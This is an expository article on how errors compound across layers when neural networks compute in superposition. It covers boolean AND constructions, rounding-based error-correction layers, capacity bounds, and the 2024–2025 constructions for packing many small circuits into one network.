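# How errors build up across layers when neural networks compute in superposition

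## Why computing with overlapping features creates noise

A neural network turns one list of numbers, which might encode an image or a piece of text, into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Theoretical work in this area usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of D neurons has width D and produces D numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in D-dimensional space.

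The numbers inside a trained network come without labels, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they represent. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In the boolean case, which most of the theory assumes, a feature is either present (1) or absent (0). A network with one neuron per feature would be easy to interpret, but in real networks many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Superposition is not the only possible explanation, because rotating a set of exactly perpendicular directions also gives neurons with mixed responses (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in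 Neural Networks*).

Stored features are of little use unless later layers can compute with them. A network computes in superposition when it performs more operations on superposed features than it has neurons and represents the results in superposition too. Because the features overlap, the result of each operation is slightly wrong, and in a deep network the next layer takes these results as its inputs.

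### Reading one feature among many

A layer can represent each feature as its own direction, an arrow of length 1 in D-dimensional space. Its output is then the sum of the arrows of the features present in the input. The dot product of this sum with a feature's own arrow gives the reading for that feature. If all the arrows were perpendicular, the reading would be exactly 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, but a D-dimensional space has room for only D perpendicular arrows. If three features lie in a plane with their arrows 120 degrees apart, for example, every pair has a dot product of −0.5. An input with only the second feature present then gives a reading of −0.5 for the first instead of 0, an error called interference.

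High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane does. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√D, and the number of directions that fit with all overlaps below some small fixed size grows exponentially with D. Sparsity keeps these overlaps from adding up to something large, because at most s features are active on any one input. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) treats sparsity as a prerequisite for superposition of any kind.

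Suppose a layer has 10,000 dimensions and stores a million features, of which 25 are active. The reading of an inactive feature should be 0, but it is a sum of 25 dot products, each about 0.01 in size and with a random sign. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms and comes to about √25 × 0.01 = 0.05. In general, with s active features and D dimensions, the interference is of order √(s/D). If all million features were active, it would be about 10, which would hide a signal of size 1.

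An error of 0.05 is typical, but a computation can fail because of a larger one. Among the million readings on a single input, the worst will be off by roughly 0.25. If someone deliberately chose the 25 active features whose arrows lean most towards that of an absent feature, the absent feature's reading could rise to about 1.

### How accurate the readings must be

The simplest thing to compute from two features is their AND, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1) if x and y are exactly 1 for present features and exactly 0 for absent ones. But this can fail if the readings are only guaranteed to be above 0.5 for present features and below 0.5 for absent ones. If both features are present and both readings are 0.51, the neuron outputs 0.02. If only the first is present, with x = 1 and y = 0.49, it outputs 0.49. The output is larger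 in the case where it should be zero, so no cut-off on the output can recover the AND.

Features that meet the looser condition are linearly separable: some direction exists along which every input with the feature scores higher than every input without it. The gap between the two groups can be as small as one likes, and therein lies the trouble. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that two features can be separable while their AND remains inseparable after any single ReLU layer. They therefore work with a stricter definition. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if every feature k has a read-off vector rₖ such that

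|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every feature k and every input x,

where a(x) is the layer's output on input x and fₖ(x) is the true value, 0 or 1. The read-off error ε is thus a worst case over features and inputs. Under this definition two neurons can read off x and y, and later layers can build on the result.

Average error can make a useful output look bad or an unreliable layer look good, although it would be easier to measure and train on. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give an example of the first problem in the forum post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024). In their example, 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and exactly one pair has an AND of 1 on a given input. An output of all zeros has a total squared error of 1. An output in which every value is off by 0.01 has a total squared error of about 50, but it is more useful because it still shows which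 AND is on. In the other direction, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that a layer can have an expected fraction of wrong gates below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs. This can happen only when the layer computes so many gates that at least one is usually wrong.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

Larger computations stack gates in layers. Hänni and colleagues define a boolean circuit as a series of layers, each with up to m gates working in parallel, where each gate takes at most two values from the layer before. The circuit is s-sparse on an input if at most s values are 1 at the start and after every layer. A layer of NOT gates breaks this condition by turning a sparse list of values into a dense one. AND gates can break it too, since 25 active features form 300 active pairs. To stay sparse, a circuit has to limit which pairs it combines.

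The test case for computing in superposition is the universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of m features in one layer. With one neuron per pair, this takes m(m−1)/2 neurons. The construction in the forum post, which Hänni and colleagues later made rigorous, needs far fewer. It works as follows when the input features are not yet in superposition.

1. Link each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and bias −1. The chance of any one link is log²m/√D. A neuron then fires when at least two features in its subset are active.
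2. For a given pair, find the neurons whose subsets contain both features. There are about log⁴m of them.
3. Average the outputs of those neurons. The average is the read-off for the AND of the pair.

The noise comes from other active features that share neurons with x and y. Suppose four neurons have links to both x and y, and one of them also has a link to w, which is active. With x and y both present, three neurons output 1 and the fourth outputs 2, so the average is 1.25 instead of 1. With only x present, the fourth neuron still outputs 1 because of x and w, so the average is 0.25 instead of 0. With a hundred shared neurons and one stray link, the error would be 0.01. For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues bound the error by order log⁴m/√D, so a width D of about log⁸m/ε² is enough for any desired error ε. The stray contributions are always positive in this construction, so they don't cancel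 when a later step adds several results.

A width that grows only with a power of log m is a huge improvement asymptotically, but much less of one at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ (with logarithms to base 2). Setting ε = 0.1 multiplies the bound by another 100, which brings it above the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons that the naive method uses, one for each pair of features. The best achievable width may be smaller than the bound, but the construction should be read as an account of the mechanism, not as a practical design.

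When the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron picks up interference through all of its links. With n links and a fixed number of active features, the interference is of order √(n/D), which is large enough to make neurons fire wrongly once n approaches D. Each neuron has links to about m·log²m/√D features, so according to the forum post, m can grow to roughly D^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. Hänni and colleagues give the matching width, m^(2/3), in their abstract, but one of their theorems has a smaller width, of order √m/ε². The simple estimate above does not reach that smaller width. Either way, a universal AND on D features yields about D²/2 results, which is too many for a second universal AND of this kind, so a deep network has to compute ANDs of only selected pairs.

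This noise does not depend on the particular way the weights are constructed. Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read off from a layer with random weights and zero biases, with an error of order 1/√D up to logarithmic factors. In the small trained networks of *Compressed Computation* (2025), freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of read-offs, and weights restricted to two values improved the loss only by a constant factor.

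### Why depth makes it worse

If each reading fed to the single AND neuron is off by at most ε, the output can be off by as much as 2ε. When x is present with a reading of 1 + ε and y is absent with a reading of ε, the output is 2ε instead of 0. When both are present with readings of 1 − ε, the output is 1 − 2ε instead of 1. When both are absent, the bias keeps the output at exactly 0 as long as ε is below one half. Independent errors would partly cancel, but they would still grow by a factor of √2. In the superposed construction, every neuron adds up readings of many features instead of two, so the factor can be larger.

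Each layer also adds interference of its own. If c is the amplification factor and η the fresh noise per layer, the error after layer l follows roughly

εₗ₊₁ = c·εₗ + η.

If each layer multiplies the existing error by c and adds fresh noise η, the error's growth depends on c. When c is below one, the error levels off at η/(1 − c), however deep the network. When c equals one, it grows by η per layer, which a network of moderate depth might tolerate. When c is above one, it grows exponentially. Even without fresh noise, an error of 0.01 that doubles at each layer reaches 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six. At 0.32, present features read at least 0.68 and absent ones at most 0.32, so they are still distinguishable. At 0.64, a present feature may read 0.36 and an absent one 0.64, so the reading can no longer reliably distinguish them.

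Making the network wider is a poor remedy. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), restating a theorem of Hänni and colleagues, puts the read-off error from one layer of ANDs at order 1/√D for fixed s, up to logarithms. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many neurons. When errors double at each layer, halving the error allows one more layer, so ten more layers would take about a million times the width. Hänni and colleagues write that simply stacking such layers gives "(potentially) exponentially growing error". The growth is only potential because doubling is a worst case, and the argument doesn't show that every stacked network reaches it. But a construction meant to work on nearly all inputs has to rule out that worst case.

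### What the 2024 forum post left open

In an Alignment Forum post from early 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni showed that, besides the universal AND, a single layer can compute up to about D² selected ANDs when the inputs are in superposition, or roughly one for every weight in the layer. Adler and Shavit later proved that this is close to the maximum, because a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of such ANDs can produce at most on the order of D²/log D of them. The post also extended the method to ANDs of more than two features. Since every boolean function of a few variables is a weighted sum of ANDs (the exclusive or of x and y, for instance, is x + y − 2·AND(x, y)), one layer can in principle make all such functions of its inputs readable.

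Small errors matter so much because even a linear function can approximate AND with a modest error. Without any ReLU, (x + y)/2 − 1/4 is within 1/4 of the AND of x and y. But adding two such approximations, for the pairs (x, y) and (z, w), gives a linear function that weights all four variables equally, so the pairing is lost. The nonlinear layer is useful because it brings the error well below 1/4, and anything that raises the error again reduces that benefit.

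The post notes that the read-off errors "compound from layer to layer" and leaves the problem to future work. The group hoped that some modification would keep the errors in check, but in the meantime expected superposed networks to emulate only sparse circuits with few layers. Adler and Shavit likewise describe the technique as limited to one layer because errors accumulate. The post's open problems include understanding how errors propagate through several layers, and either finding sparse components that correct them or arguing that none could exist. By that summer, with Lawrence Chan as a fourth author, the group had such a component, an extra layer that returns the same boolean features with less noise.

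## Rounding layers that keep boolean circuits reliable

A boolean feature is either 0 or 1, so rounding a reading of 0.9 to 1, or one of 0.1 to 0, removes the error completely. Digital electronics keeps long computations reliable in much the same way. But rounding each of the m readings separately takes at least one neuron per feature, and a superposed network has fewer neurons than features. Hänni and colleagues round the neurons instead of the features. They choose a code in which the correct value of every neuron is a small whole number, so rounding can remove each neuron's noise.

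### Inside the correction layer

The layer takes noisy features in superposition and returns the same features in a new superposed code. Suppose D = 10,000 and at most s = 16 features are active.

1. Read each feature with a dot product. The readings are close to 0 or 1, each with an error of at most ε.
2. Write each reading, with random signs, to a random set of about √(D/s) neurons, here 25. Each neuron adds up what it receives. With exact readings, a present feature would add +1 or −1 to each of its neurons and an absent one would add nothing, so every sum would be a whole number.
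3. Round each sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. To read a feature in the new code, multiply the rounded values of its 25 neurons by their signs and take the average.

Reading and writing are both linear, so a single D × D weight matrix can do both, and the network never has to hold the m readings separately. The rounding uses pairs of ReLUs to form steps. The function 3·[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)] is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Four such steps, two on each side of zero, form a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it removes errors smaller than 1/3. Each staircase takes eight ReLUs, so correcting 10,000 values takes 80,000. The asymptotic results leave out this constant factor.

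All of this depends on the correct sums being whole numbers. If a circuit's signals can take any real value, there is no fixed set of values for the staircase to round to.

The new readings still contain error because features share neurons. Any two features have on average 1/s neurons in common, so a given feature shares about one neuron with all the active features together. That one neuron shifts an average over √(D/s) neurons by about √(s/D), or 0.04 in the example. Storing s features in D dimensions causes interference of the same order, so the layer reduces accumulated error only to the level that storage alone would cause.

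### Interference and collisions

The rounding fails if reading errors push a neuron more than 1/3 away from its correct value. Each neuron has links to about m/√(sD) features, whose errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical shift is ε times the square root of that number. Hänni and colleagues therefore require the input error ε to be below roughly D^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)), up to logarithms. Their derivation puts s^(1/4) in the numerator instead, but the stated condition is safe because it is stricter by a factor of √s, and the two agree for s = 1. A shift just past 1/3 is only partly corrected. If the correct value is 0, the staircase reduces 0.4 to 0.2, but it raises 0.6 to 0.8.

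Collisions can cause errors even when every reading is exact. Two active features sharing a neuron cause no error, because the staircase covers their possible sums of −2, 0 and 2. If three share a neuron with the same sign, the staircase cuts their sum from 3 to 2. With 16 active features and 10,000 neurons, this happens somewhere in the layer on about one input in fifty, and it changes the reading of any feature that uses the affected neuron by 1/25. The proof assumes s is below D^(1/3), about 22 here, which keeps the error from collisions no larger than the error from ordinary sharing.

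### Where the limit of D^1.5 comes from

A correction layer is useful only if it accepts more error than it returns. It returns about √(s/D), so the condition on the input error becomes

√(s/D) < D^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)), or equivalently m < (D/s)^1.5.

For small s, the number of features can therefore grow to about D^1.5, ignoring logarithms.

The constants matter a lot at realistic widths. If D is again 10,000 but only one feature is active at a time, collisions are impossible. Each feature now writes to 100 neurons, and read errors are 0.01. With m = 40,000 features, each neuron has links to 400 of them, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, inside the margin. With m = 1,000,000, exactly D^1.5, each neuron has links to 10,000 features, and the typical shift is 1, three times the margin. The D^1.5 limit describes how capacity grows with width, and the actual capacity at a given width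 is much lower.

The proof needs every neuron to round correctly, so even a typical shift of 0.2 is too large. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, about a tenth of the neurons will be off by more than 1/3. The worst of 10,000 neurons has a shift about 3.9 times the typical one, so the typical shift has to stay below 0.085. That allows about 73 links per neuron and 7,300 features, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so by this standard there is no superposition left. Moreover, when the input error is 0.01, the layer returns an error at least as large. It could reduce an error of 0.02 to 0.01 only if it held no more than about 1,800 features. With read errors of 1/√D, the same calculation allows more features than dimensions only above a width of roughly 22,500. At a width of a million, it allows 4.6 times as many features as dimensions.

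A real network might do better than this, because each reading averages over many neurons and can tolerate a few misrounded ones. At m = 40,000, the same normal approximation suggests that misrounded neurons would add only about 0.01 to a typical reading. But the proof does not cover that case, and the added error would be as large as the incoming one.

### Circuits of any depth

Hänni and colleagues compute a whole circuit by alternating AND layers with correction layers. Suppose the error after a correction is δ. The next AND layer turns it into c·δ + η, where c is the amplification factor and η is the fresh noise, and the next correction brings it back to δ. The error doesn't grow exponentially even if c is greater than one, as long as c·δ + η stays within the range that the correction layer can handle.

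Their theorem covers circuits of width m and depth L, where L can be any polynomial in m. A network of depth 2L and width of order m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithmic factors, computes such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is s-sparse. The exponent 2/3 comes from setting m equal to the D^1.5 limit and solving for the network width D.

The chance of failure does accumulate with depth. The construction draws its weights at random, and an unlucky draw can overload a neuron. For each step, the probability of this falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. The total probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, so it remains negligible over a polynomial number of steps. For instance, if each of a million steps failed with probability 10⁻¹², the whole computation would fail with probability at most 10⁻⁶.

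The randomness is in the weights, so the guarantee holds for any fixed input, even one picked by an adversary who has not seen the weights. When s is constant, there are only about m^s possible inputs, few enough that some single choice of weights works on all of them.

The paper proves in its appendix that the correction layer works, but it only sketches the argument for composing layers in a few sentences. The missing steps look manageable. The appendix's guarantees hold for any input whose readings are within a given error, regardless of where that error came from, which is what chaining requires. The widths are also compatible, since an AND layer has an output error of about s/√D, and substituting this into the correction layer's condition gives a width of order m^(2/3)·s^(5/3), slightly less than the theorem allows.

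### A narrower network and a lower bound

Adler and Shavit's construction also works at arbitrary depth, with a width of only about √m·log m for m outputs. It encodes each feature in a random set of only about log m neurons. In the simplest version, each input feeds a single AND.

1. Estimate each input by averaging over its neurons.
2. Give each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and write both of its inputs there with a bias of −1. Apart from interference, these neurons output 1 only if both inputs are present.
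3. Average over each channel to get the value of the AND, and write the results to fresh random sets of neurons.
4. Use a few more bias-and-ReLU steps to turn values below 1/2 into 0 and values near 1 into 1.

The last step restores the code exactly, so the next layer starts with no error. An input that feeds many ANDs would disturb too many channels, so Adler and Shavit use separate methods for inputs that feed more than m^(1/4) of them.

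The network can be narrower because each feature uses fewer neurons. In the code of Hänni and colleagues, most absent features share a neuron with some active feature, so their readings are slightly wrong. With only log m neurons per feature, most absent features share no neurons with active features and their readings are exactly 0, which leaves far fewer errors to add up.

However, the width of this construction depends strongly on sparsity. The basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and allowing s of them multiplies the width by about s·2^s·log m. For s = 10, the factor s·2^s is about 10,000, compared with 100 for s² in the other construction. At a million features, √m is only ten times smaller than m^(2/3), so this construction loses its width advantage once more than a few features are active.

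The earlier bound of about D²/log D computed features comes from a counting argument. The outputs can list m distinct ANDs in m! orders, and each order is a different function. A network that can be set to compute any of these functions needs enough parameters to distinguish them all, which takes at least log₂(m!) bits, or about m·log m. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a constant number of D × D weight matrices holds about D² bits, so D must be at least of order √(m·log m). Adler and Shavit show that the bound holds even if the network is wrong on a constant fraction (below one half) of a suitable set of test inputs. It also holds for any activation function. The D^1.5 limit is thus specific to one construction, and better error correction could in principle raise it, but not beyond about D²/log D.

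### What counts as reliable

Both constructions aim to get every output right. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the width needed for this with the widths needed to meet weaker and stronger standards. They also gave the earlier example of a layer that fails on most inputs even though only a tiny fraction of its gates are wrong. They store m features in random directions and use one threshold unit for each pair. The unit adds the two readings and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The correct sums are 0, 1 and 2, so the obvious cut-off is 1.5. The widths below apply when m is so much larger than s that log s is small compared with log m.

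| Standard | Width with cut-off 1.5 | Width with best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong gates goes to zero | any D much larger than s | the same |
| Every gate is correct on a typical input | 8·s·ln m | 2·s·ln m |
| The expected number of wrong gates goes to zero | 16·s·ln m | 4·s·ln m |
| Every gate is correct on every input | of order s²·ln m | not determined |

The best cut-off is above 1.5 because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two and so have more chances to produce an extreme error.

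Getting every gate right on a typical input takes less width than making the expected number of errors small, because gates share readings. One unusually high reading can make a huge number of gates fail together, and these rare events account for most of the expected errors. In a simulation with 1,024 active features out of m = 1,024⁶⁴, Li and colleagues found no wrong gate in any of 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of wrong gates per draw was about 3 × 10¹⁹.

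A deep circuit needs to meet at least the second standard, because a single wrong gate can make every later result that depends on it wrong. An average loss over gates only measures how well the circuit meets the first standard.

The last row of the table covers an adversary who knows the feature directions and picks active features that all lean towards the same gate. The interference then grows in proportion to s instead of √s, so protecting against it takes roughly s times the width. Hänni and colleagues' guarantee for adversarial inputs is weaker when s grows with m, because it assumes the adversary chooses the inputs without seeing the weights.

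### A width budget for several layers

Li and colleagues also prove a bound for multi-layer circuits, and here they do write out the argument from layer to layer. In their model, all layers read from and write to one shared D-dimensional vector. Each input and each gate output has its own random direction, and the network adds that direction to the vector when the value is 1. Let Q be the total number of gate evaluations, or reads, and K the largest number of active directions in the vector before any read. For any fixed δ > 0, every gate is correct with high probability if

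D ≥ (1 + δ)·K·ln Q / κ,

where 2κ is the smallest squared margin of any gate, that is, the squared distance between a correct sum and the cut-off after scaling the gate's weights to length 1. For an AND with cut-off 1.5, κ is 1/16, so the width has to be slightly more than 16·K·ln Q.

The proof compares the network with an ideal run in which all earlier gates are correct. If no read would fail in the ideal run, the real run matches it at every step. The chance of any failure is therefore at most the sum of the individual reads' chances of failing. Because each of these chances falls exponentially with D/K, the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of reads. With K = 100, the required width is about 22,000 for a million reads and about 33,000 for a billion.

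Depth can still increase the required width, which grows in proportion to K. If nothing removes old values, K counts the active results of all earlier layers, so a circuit that adds 25 active results per layer reaches K = 1,000 after 40 layers. If the network exactly erases each value when that value is no longer needed, K is only the largest number in use at one time. In the alternating network of Hänni and colleagues, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so K does not accumulate with depth. But the bound does not supply the missing proof for that network, because it assumes that every value gets a fresh direction. Li and colleagues leave error correction and the reuse of directions to further analysis.

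## Packing many small networks into one, and the noise that comes back

Rounding can correct errors in a boolean circuit because the correct values come from a short, fixed list. Many computations have no such list. For instance, a network that rotates a vector has to pass arbitrary real numbers from layer to layer. In October 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research extended the framework of Hänni and colleagues from boolean gates to whole neural networks. They pack T small networks, called circuits, into one large network, on the condition that only z circuits are active for any input, with z much smaller than T. Inactive circuits receive an input of zero.

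Suppose each small circuit has width d and the large network has width D. If every circuit has its own neurons, the network has room for D/d circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel argued that sharing neurons raises this to about D²/(z·d²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where z is the number of circuits active at once. Capacity would then depend on the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons, because a layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of a small circuit has d². With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 1, the network would fit a thousand circuits without sharing and about a million with sharing.

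### The 2024 construction

The small and large networks in this construction both have a residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network and that each layer adds its output to. For simplicity, suppose the stream has as many dimensions as each layer has neurons.

1. Give each circuit a random d-dimensional subspace of the large stream. The stream then holds the sum of the active circuits' vectors, each in its own subspace.
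2. At each layer, project the stream onto every circuit's subspace and multiply the result by that circuit's input weights.
3. Send each product to about log D randomly chosen neurons instead of one.
4. Average over these copies to recover the value of the small circuit's neuron, multiply by the circuit's output weights, and add the result to the stream in the circuit's subspace.

The large network does this for all circuits at once, because its weight matrices are sums of T matrices, one per circuit.

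Read-in interference arises because the subspaces overlap. A unit vector in one random subspace has a projection of length about √(d/D) in another, or 0.03 in the example. Interference also arises because each large neuron is shared by about (Td/D)·log D circuits and adds up the noise that all of them read. With z active circuits, the total is about √(zTd²·log D/D²). Keeping this below the circuits' noise tolerance gives the claimed capacity.

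Read-out interference happens when two active circuits share a neuron, which then has the wrong value. The copies in step 3 protect against this. If few circuits are active, only a small fraction of any neuron's copies have the wrong value, and the chance of a larger fraction goes to zero as D grows.

### Where the layer-by-layer argument fails

The proof for deep networks used induction. It assumed that the stream entering a layer holds the correct vectors plus a small error, and tried to show that the stream leaving the layer does too. Linda Linsefors redid the calculation and got the same noise for one layer, but found that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. Bushnaq later wrote in a forum comment that the output weights were faulty, because adding up a separate read-out for every circuit is extremely noisy. He credited Linsefors with the correction.

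The problem is in step 4. When a neuron fires for an active circuit, the output weights of every other circuit that uses this neuron also write a fraction of its activity into their own subspaces, even though those circuits are inactive. This happens because switching a circuit off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in the matrix.

The leak into any one inactive circuit is small, about √(d/D) of the signal on average. But all T circuits are exposed to it, and T independent leaks of this size add up to a vector about √(Td/D) times as long as the signal. Suppose the large network with D = 10,000 holds T = 50,000 circuits of width 10. Together the circuits have 500,000 neurons per layer, so the factor is √50, or about 7. The stream leaving the layer therefore contains about seven times as much noise as signal, far more than the induction allows.

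One layer of this does little damage. An active circuit is affected only by the noise that falls into its own subspace, about 0.03 × 7 = 0.22, and can still work with its input. The next layer, however, passes the whole noise vector through the weights of all 50,000 circuits, which multiplies it by about seven again. The noise therefore grows exponentially, as in the recurrence for stacked AND layers, with an amplification factor of √(Td/D). This factor exceeds one whenever Td is larger than D, meaning the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network. If Td were smaller than D, every circuit could have its own neurons and superposition would be unnecessary.

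### The 2025 repair

Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in June 2025. It drops the residual stream and uses plain layers, each of which takes only the previous layer's output. (They write that a version with a residual stream is possible but needs a different embedding.) The weight matrix of each layer is still a sum over all circuits:

Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ · wₜˡ · Uₜˡ⁻¹.

Here Uₜˡ⁻¹ reads circuit t from the previous layer by averaging over the copies of each of its neurons, wₜˡ is the circuit's weight matrix, and Eₜˡ writes each result to S neurons of the new layer, where S is the embedding redundancy. Active circuits still leak into inactive ones, but the repair limits how far the leaks can spread.

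First, it controls which circuits share neurons. The large layer has d blocks of D/d neurons, and the first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which tend to fire together, therefore never share a neuron in the large layer. Within a block, each circuit uses S evenly spaced neurons, with spacings chosen so that any two circuits share at most one. With S = 3, a circuit on neurons 0, 5 and 10 and another on 0, 7 and 14 share only neuron 0. A spacing of 10 can't be used alongside 5, because a circuit on 0, 10 and 20 would share both 0 and 10 with the first circuit.

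This rule limits the redundancy. Each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in a block, and no other circuit can use the same pair, so T·S(S − 1) is at most about (D/d)². In the example, S can be at most 4. The spacing scheme falls somewhat short of this limit, so we can take S = 3, and 150 circuits then share each large neuron.

Second, the construction reshuffles the allocation at every layer, so circuits that share neurons in one layer usually don't share them in the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed that this was needed only when they coded the construction.

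Third, the ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a little noise does not switch on an inactive circuit's neurons if their inputs are far enough below zero. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly zero. Noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit uses, which are 30 of the 10,000 in the example.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

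- The number of active circuits z is much smaller than D/d.
- Small noise in an inactive circuit does not change its activations at the next layer.
- All activations of an inactive circuit are zero.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The second assumption fails for many natural circuits. For example, a plain rotation turns a small noise vector into another small noise vector, not into zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq fix this by adding an on-indicator, a boolean value inside the circuit that indicates whether it is active, which takes two extra neurons per circuit. They later added a fifth assumption, that an active circuit does not amplify errors relative to its signal, and they say their argument had depended on it all along.

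### Three sources of error

Linsefors and Bushnaq split the error in each circuit into three parts.

The embedding overlap error is the direct leak from active circuits into circuits that share their neurons. In the example, two circuits share neurons with probability S²d/D = 0.9%, so one active circuit overlaps with about 450 of the 50,000. In each of these, one of the three copies contains the active circuit's value, so the circuit reads a third of that value. Averaged over all circuits, the squared error is 0.009 × (1/3)² = 0.001, which equals d/D because S cancels. For z active circuits, the typical error is √(zd/D) in an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)d/D) in an active one. Redundancy doesn't change this typical error, but it limits the worst case to z/S, which occurs when a circuit overlaps with every active one. With one active circuit, the typical error of 0.03 is misleading because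 about 450 circuits have an error of a third and the rest have none. Silencing works only if the circuits can tolerate an error of a third.

The propagation error is the error a layer passes on from the layer before. Each of the 450 affected circuits multiplies its noise by its weights and sends the result to its neurons in layer 2. Most of those neurons stay silent, but about 0.9% of the 450 circuits, or four, now share a neuron with the active circuit, and that neuron has to stay open. The active circuit reads a third of each one's noise, which is a ninth of the original signal if the weights preserve lengths. Four such contributions in random directions add up to √4 × 1/9, or about 0.22. Without the reshuffling, all 450 would still share a neuron with the active circuit, and the error would be √450 × 1/9, or about 2.4.

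The third part, the ReLU activation error, occurs when noise wrongly switches a neuron on or off. It adds nothing to the estimate because the other two parts already count that noise. For example, if the correct input to a neuron is 0.2 and noise lowers it by 0.3, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 0.2, and this error of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.3 already counted.

The inactive circuits receive a fresh leak of size √(zd/D) at every layer, but silencing removes most of the old one, so their error does not accumulate. The active circuits keep their old error and receive new noise at each layer. Because the contributions are independent, their squares add, and from layer 2 onward the error is about

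√((l − 1)·z·T·d²/D²).

The biggest error does not occur at layer 1 because the inputs have no noise. The construction can do each circuit's first matrix multiplication while it places the inputs, so the first layer doesn't need to read anything from a noisy code. For the running example with z = 1, ignoring constant factors, the errors are as follows.

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuit | Active circuit if nothing silences the inactive ones |
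|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 11 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 1.0 | astronomically large |

With the repair, noise grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially, but it still has no upper limit. After about twenty layers, the noise is as large as the signal. The square-root formula also holds only while errors stay within the tolerance of the inactive circuits. Once noise activates neurons that should be silent, those neurons create new paths for more noise.

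### Computation and storage capacity

The typical error is smaller than the signal only if zTd²/D² is below one, which allows about D²/(z·d²) circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel claimed this same capacity, so their conclusion about parameters still holds despite the mistake in the argument.

Making every circuit work on every input is harder. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the errors as draws from a normal distribution, for which the largest of n draws is about √(2·ln n) times the typical size. There are roughly Tᶻ possible sets of active circuits, so ln n is about z·ln T. Multiplying the squared error by this gives z²·T·d²·log T/D², and requiring that to be small gives

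T_max ≈ D²/(z²·d²), up to logarithms.

The rule about shared neurons gives the same limit on T. It allows S to be at most about D/(d·√T). The worst overlap error, z/S, is below one only if S exceeds z, so T must be below about D²/(z²d²).

In the example, the formula without logarithms gives a million circuits, but the logarithm lowers that number substantially. With 50,000 circuits, the typical error at layer 2 is 0.22 and the largest is estimated at about 1, as large as the signal. Reducing the largest error to 0.5 would limit the network to about 13,000 circuits, still 13 times as many as with separate neurons. This estimate is rough because so few circuits are active that only about four contributions make up the error at layer 2, and a sum of four terms is not very close to normally distributed. The squared error also contains the factor l − 1, so a network ten times as deep can hold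 only about a tenth as many circuits for the same final error.

A layer can store far more circuits than it can compute with. If it only has to hold the circuits' vectors for a final read-off, Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the limit at about (1/d)·exp(D/(8zd)) circuits, or roughly 10⁵³ in the example. Storing a vector requires only a direction for each of its components, but computing with it also requires weights, which stay in the matrix whether or not the circuit is in use. T therefore appears in the noise formula for computation even when only one circuit is active.

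If the circuits are unrelated, a better construction could hardly change the basic scaling, because the large network's parameters must contain the information that specifies them all. Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to make the same point for boolean gates. Shi and colleagues stress that their bound applies to an architecture that must be able to implement any task in a large family, and that a particular function may need much less. Circuits that do similar things could likewise share parts of the network and take up less room, but their errors might then point in the same direction instead of cancelling. Linsefors and Bushnaq also caution that their result may not carry over to circuits that use each other's outputs.

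### Why real-valued signals keep their errors

The ReLU can remove noise from an inactive circuit because the correct value there is known to be zero. An active circuit has to use the sloping part of the function, where a change in the input changes the output. If its signal is 0.62 and noise adds 0.05, the result looks the same as a correct signal of 0.67, and a function flat enough to remove the difference would also erase real differences between inputs. One could restrict a real-valued signal to a grid of allowed values and round to that, as in a boolean circuit, but this would reduce precision and require extra layers.

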